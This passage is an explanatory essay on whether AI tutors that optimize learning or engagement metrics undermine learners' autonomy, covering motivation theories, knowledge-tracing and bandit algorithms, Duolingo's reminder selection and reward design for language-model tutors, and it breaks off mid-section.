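# Do AI tutors that optimize learning metrics undermine learners' autonomy?

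## Learning metrics, AI tutors and three meanings of autonomy

An AI tutor is software that teaches one learner at a time and adapts to what the learner does. Some run on a language model, the technology behind chatbots, but many older ones do not. According to *Expert Cognition Dashboard* (2026), AI tutors often adapt to a record of performance: right and wrong answers, clicks and time, and estimates of skill. An adaptive learning platform is an AI tutor that uses estimates of skill to choose exercises.

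Developers and schools can use the same records to judge whether a tutor works. This raises a worry because psychologists of motivation have long warned that people who feel pushed toward a result tend to lose interest in the activity. If this also happens with software, an AI tutor could raise a pupil's scores but leave her less inclined, or less able, to learn without it. *Who Designs the Designer?* (2026) argues that most current educational AI relies on streaks (counts of days or weeks of unbroken use), points, badges and notifications, all of which the main psychological theory in this area classes as controlling.

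### One session and the numbers it moves

Suppose a twelve-year-old is practising fractions. Her program is a composite of two real products: MATHia, an adaptive maths program from the company Carnegie Learning, and Khan Academy, a nonprofit's site of free lessons and exercises.

The program picks each problem for the student and shows a ring beside it for every skill in the set. Carnegie Learning's *Understanding Mastery and Concept Builder Workspaces in MATHia* explains that a ring starts at zero, rises when she answers correctly, and falls when she makes a mistake or asks for the answer. Hints don't lower it unless they give the answer to a step. Carnegie Learning's *Monitoring My MATHia Progress with the Progress Meter and the Skillometer* describes the ring as a prediction of how likely she is to be able to show the skill again. It is not her percentage of right answers. Problems continue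 until every ring turns green or she reaches a maximum, so she cannot know in advance how many she will have to do. If she reaches the maximum, the program marks the set "not mastered" and moves her on.

On Wednesday her phone reminds her to keep her streak alive. This detail comes from Khan Academy, where learners switch on reminders themselves. Its article *Keeping your streak alive* recommends them as a nudge for students with busy schedules.

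By then her skill estimates have gone up, and perhaps her total for the whole course has too. Khan Academy's *How is my mastery percentage calculated?* explains that a learner who has reached one of the top two levels on 5 of 20 skills stands at 25%, so one more skill would take her to 30%. Skill estimates and course totals are score metrics, which measure answers, mastery or test results. The session also added to her minutes, completed sessions and daily streak, which are engagement metrics, or measures of use. Khan Academy's post reports that half a million students kept a streak alive in one week, and Pulse 2.0 (2026) reports that 84% of the current daily users of Duolingo, the language-learning app, come back the next day.

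A metric becomes an objective when a tutor's algorithm or developers try to raise it, and the objective can differ from anything on the learner's screen. In a letter to shareholders, Duolingo favours ways of making money that "aren't at odds with" growth in daily active users. The user count works as an objective here because the company uses it to help decide which features to build. MATHia's rings are a less clear case because the program uses them to decide when a student may move on, which is different from searching for whatever makes the rings rise fastest.

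Studies of tutors often report their results as effect sizes, written d or SD. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.5 means that the average member of the higher group scores above about 69% of the other group.

### Self-determination theory

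The worry draws on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from research in the 1970s and set out in a 1985 book. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) names three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is a sense of initiative and ownership in one's actions. Competence is the feeling that one can succeed and grow, and relatedness is a sense of belonging and connection. According to the theory, people tend to learn willingly when their surroundings meet these needs, and frustrating any of the three damages both motivation and well-being.

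The theory sorts motives by how far a person experiences them as her own, and the student in the fractions session could have any of them. If she sees no point in the exercise and clicks through it, she is in the state Ryan and Deci call amotivation. She may work because her teacher has promised a reward (external regulation), or because she would feel ashamed to lose a forty-day streak (introjected regulation, where she puts the pressure on herself). These two make up controlled motivation. She may also work because she wants to become an engineer and thinks fractions matter for that (identified regulation), because careful work fits with everything else she cares about (integrated regulation), or because she finds the problems interesting or enjoyable in themselves (intrinsic motivation). These last three make up autonomous motivation, so a student can be autonomously motivated even when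 she is bored. People usually act from several motives at once.

Bureau, Howard and colleagues (2021), in *Pathways to Student Motivation*, pooled 144 samples with about 79,000 students and found that, of the three needs, competence predicted self-determined motivation most strongly, followed by autonomy and then relatedness. The data are correlational, so they don't establish causation. They still complicate the worry about autonomy, because a tutor that chooses all of a struggling student's problems may increase her motivation overall if it makes her feel capable for the first time.

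### What makes instruction controlling

Controlling instruction pressures learners to think, feel or act in a particular way, regardless of their perspective. Autonomy-supportive instruction considers the learner's perspective, explains the reasons for a task and offers real choices. Ryan and Deci cite a study by Reeve and Jang (2006) that correlated specific teacher behaviors with students' reported motivation. Students reported more autonomous motivation when teachers listened, left time for independent work, acknowledged progress and gave a hint when a student seemed stuck. They reported less when teachers issued directives, told students the answer, held on to the learning materials and used words such as "should" and "have to".

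The fullest list comes from Ahmadi, Noetel and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification System for Teachers' Motivational Behaviors Recommended in Self-Determination Theory Interventions*. Over three rounds, a panel of 34 experts settled on 57 teacher behaviours and rated the likely effect of each on motivation, from −3 (strongly negative) to +3 (strongly positive). The table shows the six behaviours they rated highest for supporting autonomy and all five they classed as thwarting it. The right-hand column illustrates each behaviour with a software example that does not come from the panel.

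| Teacher behaviour | Mean rating | What it might look like in an AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Allow student input or choice | +2.32 | The learner picks one of three suitable topics |
| Teach in students' preferred ways | +2.09 | Word problems draw on a sport she follows |
| Provide rationales | +2.02 | A line explains what this skill is for |
| Let students progress at their own pace | +1.91 | No timer |
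| Use invitational language | +1.83 | "You may want to try this one" |
| Ask students how they find the lessons | +1.55 | A short question whose answer changes the next session |
| Use pressuring language | −2.24 | "You must finish this today" |
| Set up activities that exclude some students | −1.82 | A fast learner waits for a locked lesson |
| Set pressuring deadlines | −1.53 | A countdown to the end of a streak |
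| Use praise as a contingent reward | −1.34 | Applause only for doing the assigned task |
| Exhibit solutions or answers | −1.23 | The full solution appears when she stalls |

These ratings are the opinions of experts who work with the theory, including Ryan. Ahmadi and colleagues note that nobody has yet pooled studies to measure the effect of each behaviour separately. The ratings also cover teachers' behaviour, and a teacher's sentence may affect learners differently when a program displays it.

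Adaptive tutors still provide some of the support on the list. Almost by design, they let students work at their own pace. The panel gave one of its highest ratings, +2.28, to setting tasks of the right difficulty, which it counted as support for competence, and choosing such tasks is the purpose of an adaptive platform. MATHia's rule that students lose progress for taking an answer but not for taking a hint is harder to classify, because it discourages them from simply taking the answer but does so with a penalty.

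Ryan and Deci distinguish structure from control. Structure means clear goals, consistent rules and feedback that helps a learner see how she is doing, while control means pressure. Teaching can have both or only one, and Ryan and Deci favour teaching that is high in structure and in autonomy support. In the studies they review, students who get both report more autonomous motivation, use more strategies for managing their own study and feel less anxious. Choice is not a reliable sign of autonomy, because options that nobody wants do nothing for it, and a learner with no options can still feel autonomous if she accepts the value of what she is doing. So a program that picks every problem, in a fixed order and with a firm standard for moving on, is highly structured but need not be controlling.

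Much then depends on how the learner experiences a feature, which Ryan and Deci call its functional significance. Feedback works as information when it helps her improve or shows what she does well, and as control when she feels it pressing her toward a result. A streak, or a ring that drops after a mistake, could be either, so the verdict in *Who Designs the Designer?* is too quick. A reminder that a student switched on to help her keep her own plan differs from a daily alert that plays on her guilt, even if the messages are identical. Rewards attached to use are more concerning. In Khan Academy's redesigned classroom version, students earn gems as they work, which count toward class challenges and unlock accessories for Khanmigo, its AI tutor. The redesign also includes a new learning queue that shows students what to work on next, which is closer to structure.

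### Felt autonomy, capacity and self-government

People who argue about whether software undermines autonomy often mean different things by "autonomy". Self-determination theory is about felt autonomy, the feeling that one's actions are willingly one's own. Researchers mostly measure it by asking people about it, and the answers may depend on more than the teaching. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students believed they had a human tutor in one session and an AI tutor in another, but the same human gave the feedback in both. They gave the supposed human higher median ratings for autonomy support, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and may be due to chance.

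Education researchers often use "autonomy" to mean an ability instead. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses Henri Holec's 1981 definition of learner autonomy as "the ability to take charge of one's own learning". A learner with this ability sets her goals, chooses materials and methods, tracks her progress and judges the result. She asks for help without coming to depend on it. This overlaps heavily with self-regulated learning, psychologists' term for setting goals, monitoring progress and adjusting one's own study. Because autonomy in this sense is a skill, a learner can have it even when she feels pressured.

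Philosophers usually use "autonomy" to mean self-government, or living by principles or values that one endorses on reflection. Dai and colleagues trace this idea to Kant, who held that moral agency consists in acting on principles one has rationally chosen for oneself. Self-government and felt autonomy can each occur without the other. A student who stays up until midnight to save a streak may feel eager and unpressured, yet on reflection would rather have slept. Another student signs up for a strict revision program because she wants to be a nurse. She resents it every evening but would sign up again.

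An AI tutor can increase one kind of autonomy while reducing another. Suppose a chatbot immediately answers every question a student asks. He decides when to ask, nobody directs him, and he may well feel freer than he does in class, but he stops planning how to approach problems and checking his steps. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026), on the research field of artificial intelligence in education, describes this as a paradox in which tools that feel empowering take control away from learners and make them dependent.

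One of two randomized trials by Dai and colleagues comes close to a real case of students feeling freer while their capacity for autonomy falls. The trial had 266 high-school physics students, and one group could use AI help whenever they chose for five weeks. Among lower achievers, the help reduced learner autonomy scores by 0.383 SD, and scores on the part of the measure closest to self-regulation by 0.549 SD. High achievers with the same freedom improved in physics and lost no autonomy. The design gave students more choice, but it is an inference that the lower achievers felt freer.

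### Four links in the worry

The claim that metric-driven tutors undermine motivation is really a chain of four claims:

1. The metric shapes the tutor's behaviour.
2. Learners experience that behaviour as control.
3. Felt control lowers their intrinsic motivation.
4. The loss outlasts the tutor.

Each can fail independently of the others. A company may display a mastery percentage that does not affect which problems, hints or reminders its software gives. Even when a metric does determine those choices, students may see them as useful guidance. Cognitive evaluation theory, the part of self-determination theory that deals with rewards and feedback, predicts that felt control will reduce interest, but experiments have to measure the size of the effect in software, and a gain in competence could offset it. A student who tires of an app within a week may enjoy maths as much as ever a month later.

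The full worry depends on all four claims being true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. As an illustration, if each claim had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

The links also require different evidence. Design documents and company experiments can help show whether the metric shapes behaviour, and learners' reports can help show whether they feel controlled. For intrinsic motivation, psychologists often prefer a free-choice measure, which records whether people continue an activity when nothing requires or rewards it. To show that a loss lasts, researchers need to follow up after learners stop using the tutor.

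None of this covers the student with the chatbot. He never felt controlled and may still be interested in physics, but he lost practice at running his own learning. That kind of harm bypasses the two middle links, so a motivation questionnaire could miss it entirely. To detect it, researchers have to measure self-regulation directly or test unaided performance, meaning what a learner can do after the tutor is removed.

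## What motivation theories predict

Cognitive evaluation theory is the source of the third link in the chain, which is that learners lose interest when they feel controlled. Other theories of motivation and learning predict different effects from the same software, and two recent arguments concern harms that learners might not feel.

### Cognitive evaluation theory

*Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001) applies the theory to rewards, evaluations, deadlines, competition and imposed goals. Any of these can change whether a learner sees herself or, say, the reward or deadline as the source of what she is doing, which psychologists call the perceived locus of causality. The theory predicts that her intrinsic motivation falls as she attributes her actions more to the reward or deadline. Any of these can also change how competent she feels. Feeling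 less competent lowers her intrinsic motivation, while feeling more competent raises it only if she still sees the action as her own.

A reward, score or deadline can both inform and control a learner, and its effect depends on which aspect is more prominent to her.

Gagne and Deci (2005), in *Self-determination theory and work motivation*, add surveillance to the factors that tend to shift the locus of causality outward. An adaptive tutor must record answers to adapt, so its design involves some surveillance, though a learner may never think about it.

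The predicted effect of a reward depends on what a student has to do to get it. A badge for practising ten minutes a day puts pressure on her and gives almost no evidence of her skill, so the theory predicts that she will lose interest. A badge for finishing a set adds more pressure but gives some evidence of ability if the set was hard, and Deci and colleagues expected it to do about as much harm as the first. A badge for reaching a standard is the most controlling, but it also gives the most positive evidence of her ability if she earns it. If she falls short, she gets the pressure along with evidence that she isn't good enough, roughly like a student whose program marks a set "not mastered". An unexpected badge should do no harm, because she can't have been working for it.

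The theory can explain almost any result afterwards, because researchers can call a feature informational if interest rose and controlling if it fell. To test the theory, they have to commit to a prediction beforehand or measure separately how informational and how controlling people find the feature. Deci and colleagues made their prediction beforehand. In the five studies that compared styles of praise, informational praise raised intrinsic motivation (d = 0.66) while controlling praise lowered it (d = −0.44). In *Pay for performance and employee outcomes*, Kuvaas and Ding (2025) measured both perceptions in three field studies of employees and found general support for a model in which pay affects motivation through both.

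### "Three more correct answers to reach mastery"

Suppose this message appears to the twelve-year-old practising fractions. She needed eight twenty minutes ago, so she concludes that she has nearly got it, and she credits the improvement to her own work because she solved the problems herself. She also learns something she wanted to know from the word "mastery". Cognitive evaluation theory predicts that she will find fractions more interesting than before, because her sense of competence has risen and she still sees herself as the source of the work.

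Now suppose she has wanted to stop for ten minutes. The message then reminds her of what she will lose by stopping. She does the next problem because of the count, gets it wrong, and sees the count rise from three to four. She now feels that she is working because of the program, and she also feels less able. The theory predicts that she will lose interest even if she reaches mastery that evening and does better on Friday's test.

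She is more likely to take the message as an order if her teacher grades the class on mastered skills than if he uses the same numbers to decide whom to help. The software can make that reading less likely, for example by adding that she may stop now and that her place will be saved. Her age may also matter. Deci and colleagues, quoted in *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Fang, Gerhart and Ledford, 2013), suggested that college students are better than children at separating the information a reward gives them from its control over their behavior.

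### Internalization

Many pupils never found fractions interesting, so they have little intrinsic motivation to lose. Deci and colleagues point out that a reward doesn't make a dull task interesting. For such tasks they turn to internalization, in which a person comes to see why an activity matters and adopts an outside demand as her own.

The girl might at first do her three problems because her teacher checks, then because she feels guilty about an unfinished ring, and finally because she wants to become an engineer. By then the message no longer feels like pressure to her, even though the exercises are as dull as they were in September.

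This process can stall when a learner practises out of guilt. A streak gives her a reason not to miss a day, but that reason is unrelated to fractions. Under self-determination theory, a sentence explaining what the skill is for should therefore help more than a bigger reward. The expert panel rated explaining reasons highly, which fits this view.

### Progress as its own reward

The learning progress hypothesis leads to a much more favourable forecast. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, describes curiosity as a search for activities in which one expects to improve. In his models, the intrinsic reward is proportional to the drop in the learner's errors. If her error rate on some activity was *e*₁ last week and is *e*₂ now, then in the simplest version:

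reward ∝ *e*₁ − *e*₂

Suppose a learner's error rate falls from 4% to 3% on fractions with the same denominator and from 60% to 35% on fractions with different denominators, but stays at 95% on fractions containing algebra. Her progress is 1, 25 and 0 percentage points, so fractions with different denominators should interest her most. Once her progress there levels off, the algebra may be within reach, and her interest should shift to it. The hypothesis explains why people avoid tasks that are trivial or hopelessly hard, and it does so without assuming that they prefer medium difficulty.

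Oudeyer and his colleagues rewarded a robot on an infant's play mat for how fast its predictions improved. It typically progressed from random movements to goals nobody had programmed: grasping a toy elephant, then bashing a hanging toy, and finally making sounds at a second robot that imitated it. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which people who could choose freely used their sense of their own progress to decide what to work on. It also describes a loop in which noticing that one has learned something is rewarding, which increases curiosity and leads to more learning.

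This theory can support a strong case for AI tutors. A beginner is a poor judge of her own progress, but a tutor with a record of every answer could keep her working on what she is learning fastest and show her the improvement. Raising the metric would then raise her interest too, provided the metric measured progress. A tutor that maximizes the count of mastered skills may score best by assigning skills she has almost mastered, and the theory predicts that this would soon bore her.

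The case also assumes that a learner enjoys her progress just as much when a tutor picks the activity. The hypothesis doesn't establish this, because in Oudeyer's account the learner estimates her own progress and picks the activity herself. When a tutor picks for her, she may not notice her progress. Only a trial can settle the question, such as KidLearn, which tested an algorithm of this kind with schoolchildren.

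### Rewards for real achievement

The psychologists Robert Eisenberger, David Pierce and Judy Cameron dispute cognitive evaluation theory more directly. According to their general interest theory, as Fang and colleagues explain it, a task becomes more interesting when its content and setting suggest that doing it will satisfy a person's needs or desires, and less interesting when they suggest the task is trivial. A reward matters mostly for what it symbolizes about the task. In *Effects of reward on intrinsic motivation* (Eisenberger, Pierce and Cameron, 1999), they argue that a reward for vague or minimal performance marks a task as trivial, while a reward for meeting a specific, high standard marks it as significant.

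They also think that such rewards can make people feel freer. People offer rewards when they can't simply give orders, so an offer implies that the other person may refuse it. Aselage (2005), in *Incremental Effects of Reward on Intrinsic Interest and Creativity*, a thesis that Eisenberger supervised, goes further and defends pressure. Servers who live on tips have a reason to memorize orders, move faster and charm customers, and Aselage argues that using more of their skills makes the job more interesting. On this view, a demanding mastery standard is good for students because it puts pressure on them.

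Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness, which Gear (2007) tested in *Learned Industriousness and Intrinsic Motivation*, holds that people rewarded for hard work come to find effort itself rewarding, while people rewarded for easy work learn to make less effort. The theory predicts that a streak learners can keep with one easy lesson a day would teach them to make less effort. Cognitive evaluation theory also predicts harm from such a streak, because it pressures learners to show up without giving them information about their ability.

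In *The undermining effect is a reality after all* (1999), Deci, Koestner and Ryan respond to the argument about freedom by accusing their critics of confusing locus of control with locus of causality. A student can have full control over whether she earns a badge, because it depends on her own answers, and still be answering only for the badge. The argument about freedom is also weaker in schools, because an offer implies freedom only if the person can turn it down, and a pupil usually can't decline her assigned maths program.

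Adults can quit an app if they dislike its rewards, an option students in a classroom may not have. In a study of white-collar employees in eight Taiwanese companies, Fang and colleagues report that people who respond well to performance pay tend to gravitate toward firms that offer it. If the same sorting happens with apps, people who dislike streaks quit, and the remaining users make streaks seem good for everybody. Rewards may therefore do more harm in a classroom than the experience of an app's loyal users suggests.

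### The case for letting the tutor choose

Kirschner and van Merriënboer (2013), however, in *Do Learners Really Know Best?*, call the idea that learners should have maximum control over what they learn an urban legend. The science writer Annie Murphy Paul, quoted in The Dish's *Do Autodidacts Know Best?* (2014), sets out their reasons. Novices know little about the subject, so they are badly placed to decide what to study next or how. Learners also tend to choose what they prefer, which may not be what they most need to practise.

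That argument is about learning. It extends to motivation only if a student who keeps picking badly improves slowly and feels incapable, as Bureau and colleagues' data suggest. A tutor that picks well could then raise her motivation by making her competent.

Cognitive evaluation theory doesn't rule this out, but it holds that competence raises intrinsic motivation only when the learner also feels that the work is her own. The disagreement is over whether a beginner can feel this about problems she didn't choose. She plausibly can if she trusts the tutor, much as people feel that a fitness programme is theirs even though a coach wrote it. The argument also weakens with time. A student in her second year is no longer a novice in the subject, but if she has never chosen her own problems, she may not have learned how to choose them.

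### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a harm that could leave motivation high. *Value Capture* tells of a couple on holiday in Europe who wouldn't go to the opera with a friend because it involved too few steps for their Fitbits. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more. By his definition, value capture begins when a person whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so, enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number. The simplified version then comes to dominate her reasoning. Grade point averages are one of his examples. He argues that numbers come to dominate because their clarity gives them an advantage, both in a person's own thinking and when she has to justify herself to others.

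Motivation theories suggest how the fractions student's goals could change. She starts out wanting to understand how fractions work and to be good at the sort of maths engineers use. After a year with the program, she wants green rings. She skips a puzzling question that would teach her a lot, because a wrong answer would lower her ring.

Value capture, as Nguyen describes it, resembles internalization because in both a learner adopts something from outside as her own. In internalization she adopts a reason for learning fractions, whereas in value capture she adopts the metric, such as the app's progress rings. A questionnaire could easily fail to distinguish the two. A learner who had adopted the metric would truthfully say that she enjoys the sessions and thinks they are important, so she would appear autonomously motivated. A free-choice measure inside the app would have the same problem,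 because she would carry on for the rings. Researchers would have to remove the rings and see whether she still wanted to do fractions.

Self-determination theorists can reply that integrated motivation requires an aim to fit with the rest of what a person cares about, and that an obsession with rings doesn't fit. But a questionnaire would then have to measure that fit, which items about enjoyment and importance don't do.

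Nguyen himself excludes people who use a metric as a rough guide, monitor it and change it when it stops serving them. A student who checks her ring to decide what to revise has lost nothing. A child may also have had no rich aims about fractions before she had a ring, which could be her first reason to care about them.

### Lane's autonomy paradox

In *AIED's Unfinished Mission*, H. Chad Lane, a researcher on AI in education at the University of Illinois, argues that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, which will do a whole assignment on request, feel empowering but create dependence. He attributes this paradox to a shift in the locus of causality from the learner to the tool. His claim is an interpretation of existing theory and research, and he presents no new data.

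Lane credits the warning to self-determination theory, but that theory concerns the *perceived* locus of causality, which is internal for a student who feels that he is directing the chatbot. Cognitive evaluation theory therefore gives no reason to expect his interest to fall. The paradox makes more sense as a claim about whether the student actually does the thinking. Lane draws on theories of self-regulated learning for this claim. In those theories, people become independent by repeatedly managing their own work, and the student with the chatbot misses that practice.

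Lane also uses achievement goal theory to predict which students are most at risk. A student who mainly wants a good mark has a rational reason to hand the task to the AI, while one who wants to master the subject has less to gain from doing so. Giving students more choice wouldn't solve this. Lane cites Garvin Brod's distinction between choice and agency, which also requires the capacity to make good decisions and carry them out. Lane's view here is close to that of Kirschner and van Merriënboer, though he wants tutors to build that capacity.

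### Four features compared

The table applies each theory or argument to four common features. Most entries are extrapolations from the original work, since few of these theorists had AI tutors in mind.

| Theory or argument | Mastery bar | Streak | Tutor-chosen problems | Instant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive evaluation theory | More interest if she reads it as feedback, less if she reads it as a demand | Less interest: pressure without news about skill | Less interest, unless the work still feels like her own | Little pressure, but little sense of competence |
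| Learning progress hypothesis | More interest while it reflects real improvement | No effect: days are not progress | More interest if she notices herself improving | Less interest if her own skill stops growing |
| General interest theory | More interest if the standard is specific and high | Less interest if minimal effort keeps it alive | Depends on whether the problems seem worthwhile | Less interest if the task comes to look trivial |
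| Novices choose badly | Helps: a beginner can't set her own standard | No clear prediction | More competence, then more motivation | Harm: beginners take answers they should work out |
| Value capture | The bar replaces understanding as her aim | The streak replaces learning as her aim | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Autonomy paradox | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Less practice at planning her own study | She feels capable but comes to depend on the tool |

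None of the theories in the table supports streaks, but they disagree sharply about mastery bars and tutor-chosen problems. Theory can't settle those disagreements because it predicts the direction of each effect but not its size, so it can't show how much a gain in competence counts against a loss of felt autonomy. It also can't establish how most twelve-year-olds interpret a message about three more correct answers.

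Even the best-tested of these theories rests on narrow evidence. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, a comparison of research in psychology and economics, notes that virtually all the psychological studies of rewards used simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing. A maths course lasts a year and includes a lot of work that many students wouldn't do for fun. The predictions also depend on which metric the tutor is designed to increase, and students may not be able to tell, since a tutor designed to increase their progress could show them the same progress bar as one designed to increase the time they spend using it.

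## What AI tutors are built to optimize

The worry that AI tutors undermine autonomy starts with the idea that a metric shapes what a tutor does. Developers often publish the rule used to pick the next exercise, the result used to choose which reminder to send, or the reward used to train a language model. These objectives differ widely and include a threshold to reach, a rate of improvement, a lesson completed after a reminder, and the later success of a simulated student.

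### Mastery estimates

Many adaptive platforms estimate skill with Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1994. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and it keeps a running probability, *p*, that she knows it. The method updates *p* using three other probabilities. The slip rate *s* is the chance that she answers wrongly despite knowing the skill, the guess rate *g* is the chance that she answers correctly without knowing it, and the learning rate *t* is the chance that she learns it from one more attempt.

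After each answer the tutor first uses Bayes' rule to revise *p* into a new value, *q*:

after a correct answer: *q* = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

after a wrong answer: *q* = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

It then allows for the chance that the attempt itself taught her something:

new *p* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*t*

Suppose the student practising fractions starts with a 0.30 probability of knowing the skill, with a slip rate of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.15. If she answers correctly, she may have known the skill (0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27) or guessed (0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14), so *q* is 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. The learning step raises this to about 0.71. A second correct answer raises it to 0.93 and a third to 0.99.

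The tutor keeps assigning problems until the estimate passes a threshold. *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning* (Noh, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.95, which it describes as consistent with earlier research. Its starting values come from TutorShop, a platform for tutors of this kind: 0.25 for prior knowledge, 0.22 for learning, 0.20 for guessing and 0.10 for slips. With those values, too, three correct answers in a row are enough to pass the threshold.

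A mistake near the end lowers the estimate sharply. If the student gets her third problem wrong, her estimate falls from 0.93 to 0.68, and she needs two more correct answers to pass. On a progress ring that moved with the estimate, she would lose a quarter of the circle for what may have been a careless slip. The drop follows from the formula rather than from any intent to punish, because a student who knows the skill should rarely get a problem wrong.

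As with MATHia's rings, the tutor uses the estimate to determine when practice ends and isn't designed to maximize it. Designers do optimize the estimate and the stopping rule together, however, often to reduce overpractice, meaning further practice of skills a student has already mastered. Noh and colleagues used records from 261 students to simulate learners with different ways of choosing which skill to practice. Overpractice was clearly highest among simulated learners who always picked the skill whose estimate could fall the least.

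Noh and colleagues accept that choosing can make students feel more autonomous and reflect more on their progress. But the overpractice measure gives those benefits no weight. If a student does five more problems because she enjoys them or wants to feel sure, the extra problems count as inefficient practice.

### Recent progress as a reward

ZPDES ("Zone of Proximal Development and Empirical Success"), an algorithm from the KidLearn project, tries to maximize learning progress. Clement, Lopes and colleagues, including Oudeyer, built it on the same idea as the learning progress hypothesis and described it in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2013).

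ZPDES is a bandit algorithm. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits": a gambler facing a row of them has to try several to find out which pays best, but also wants to spend most of her coins on the best one. In ZPDES the machines are types of exercise, and the payout is the learner's recent change in success rate. The algorithm takes her last *d* answers on one type and splits them into an older and a newer half:

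reward = share correct in the newer half − share correct in the older half

Suppose *d* is 8 and a child has tried three types of exercise about paying with coins and notes. On type A, she got one of the older four right and three of the newer four, so the reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. On type B, she went from two right to three, so the reward is 0.25. On type C, she got all eight right, so the reward is 0. The reward would also be 0 if she got all eight wrong. The algorithm therefore avoids exercises that are too easy or too hard without needing a model of the child's mind.

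Each exercise type has a weight, which the algorithm updates after every answer by shrinking the old weight a little and adding a multiple of the new reward. It then picks the next exercise at random, favoring types with higher weights. If the three weights were 0.50, 0.25 and 0, and the designers reserved a fifth of the picks for exploration, with equal odds for each type, the child would get type A 60% of the time, type B 33% and type C 7%.

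Teachers also influence which activities a child gets. An expert draws a graph of which activities must come before others, and the algorithm may choose only from those the child has unlocked. Clement and colleagues added this limit partly because an algorithm exploring freely would jump between exercises that are too easy and too hard, which could discourage children.

The child sees an object with a price, a wallet she can drag money from, and an OK button, but none of this arithmetic. She has three attempts, with extra cues each time, and after a third wrong answer the program shows her the solution and moves on. The algorithm affects her mainly by choosing the next exercise. When 7- and 8-year-olds used it in schools around Bordeaux, it skipped the harder exercises of the first type because the children were making more progress on other types.

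Even this objective measures a change in correct answers, which can differ from learning. Suppose a bored child answers carelessly and gets one of four questions right, then concentrates and gets all of the next four right. The reward is 0.75, among the highest possible, although she may have learned nothing.

Small changes to the reward also change how the tutor behaves. *Hierarchical Multi-Armed Bandits for the Concurrent Intelligent Tutoring of Concepts and Problems* (Castleman, Macar and Salleb-Aouissi, 2024) adapts ZPDES for a course on artificial intelligence and tests it on simulated students. The adapted version gives more credit for harder problems. A correct answer counts for about 0.62 at the lowest difficulty and 1.38 at the highest. A student who keeps getting half her answers right while the problems get harder therefore registers as improving, whereas the original formula would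 score her progress at zero. The adapted version also removes an activity once she has mastered it, and brings it back when a model of forgetting predicts that her memory of it has faded.

### Choosing a reminder

Duolingo uses a bandit algorithm to choose which practice reminder to send each learner each day, from a set that staff write in advance. Its engineers Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles published the method in 2020. Duolingo explains that the "payout" is a completed lesson. The company analysed about 200 million reminders, and its public copy of the data records whether each user "converted" within two hours.

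The engineers had to solve two problems that slot machines don't pose. One is that different reminders go to different people. Suppose 80% of learners with very long streaks do a lesson whatever message they get, compared with 20% of newcomers. A message about long streaks would look four times as effective as a welcome message, even though neither message changed what anyone did. Duolingo therefore compares each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner. A message that gets 22% of newcomers to practise, when the alternatives get 20%, ranks above a streak message that gets 80% when its alternatives also get 80%.

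Duolingo also found that a message was more persuasive when a learner hadn't seen it before. An ordinary bandit algorithm finds the best option and repeats it, so Duolingo's version lowers a message's score after sending it and lets the score recover over time, following the same forgetting curve that the company uses to schedule vocabulary.

Some messages to learners draw on the fear of loss. The industry site Deconstructor of Fun reproduces one from Lily, a Duolingo character: "It would be a bummer to lose that 36 day streak." Another character complains that his apprentice is ignoring him. The algorithm gets the same reward whether a learner opens the app out of guilt or interest, so it will favour messages that evoke guilt wherever they work better.

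Pressure doesn't always work better. One of the strongest messages among learners of Chinese was the plain "Time for [language]", although it was usually not the best choice for learners of English. Optimizing for engagement therefore doesn't have to produce pressure. The amount depends on which messages the staff write and which ones learners respond to. Duolingo also tests new messages on a small number of learners and adds only the best performers to the pool.

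### Training a language model to tutor

Much of what chatbot tutors do depends on how developers trained the underlying model, and they often have no formula for picking exercises. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare replies and training makes the preferred kinds of reply more likely. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, argue that this works against teaching when the ratings cover one reply at a time. Such ratings reward immediate help, so they penalize a tutor that holds back an answer or asks a question that proves useful only several turns later. A student who is stuck on her homework may well prefer the full solution to a question about what she has tried.

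Many tutors inherit this training. Vanacore, Closser and colleagues (2026) write in *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* that current conversational tutors tend to rely on a general model's default behaviour, often with only a well-written prompt on top. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) examined 88 studies of such tutors in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found an explicit teaching policy in 62 but training specifically for tutoring in only 15. Most of these tutors are therefore general models instructed to teach, though their training rewarded something else.

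Preference training can also favor guidance over answers. Adak and colleagues describe tutors trained on artificial comparisons in which the better reply guides the student and the worse one gives the answer. This training still depends on someone's opinion of a reply, whereas reinforcement learning on whole conversations can reward what the student does afterwards.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model in this way. The tutor discusses a maths problem with a second language model that plays the student. The simulated student then attempts the same problem several times, with the conversation still in front of it, and the share of correct attempts is the solve rate. Other models act as judges and check whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether it was helpful in the way a teacher should be.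 The reward for the conversation is:

reward = solve rate − *λ* × (1 if any judge rejects the conversation, 0 if all accept it)

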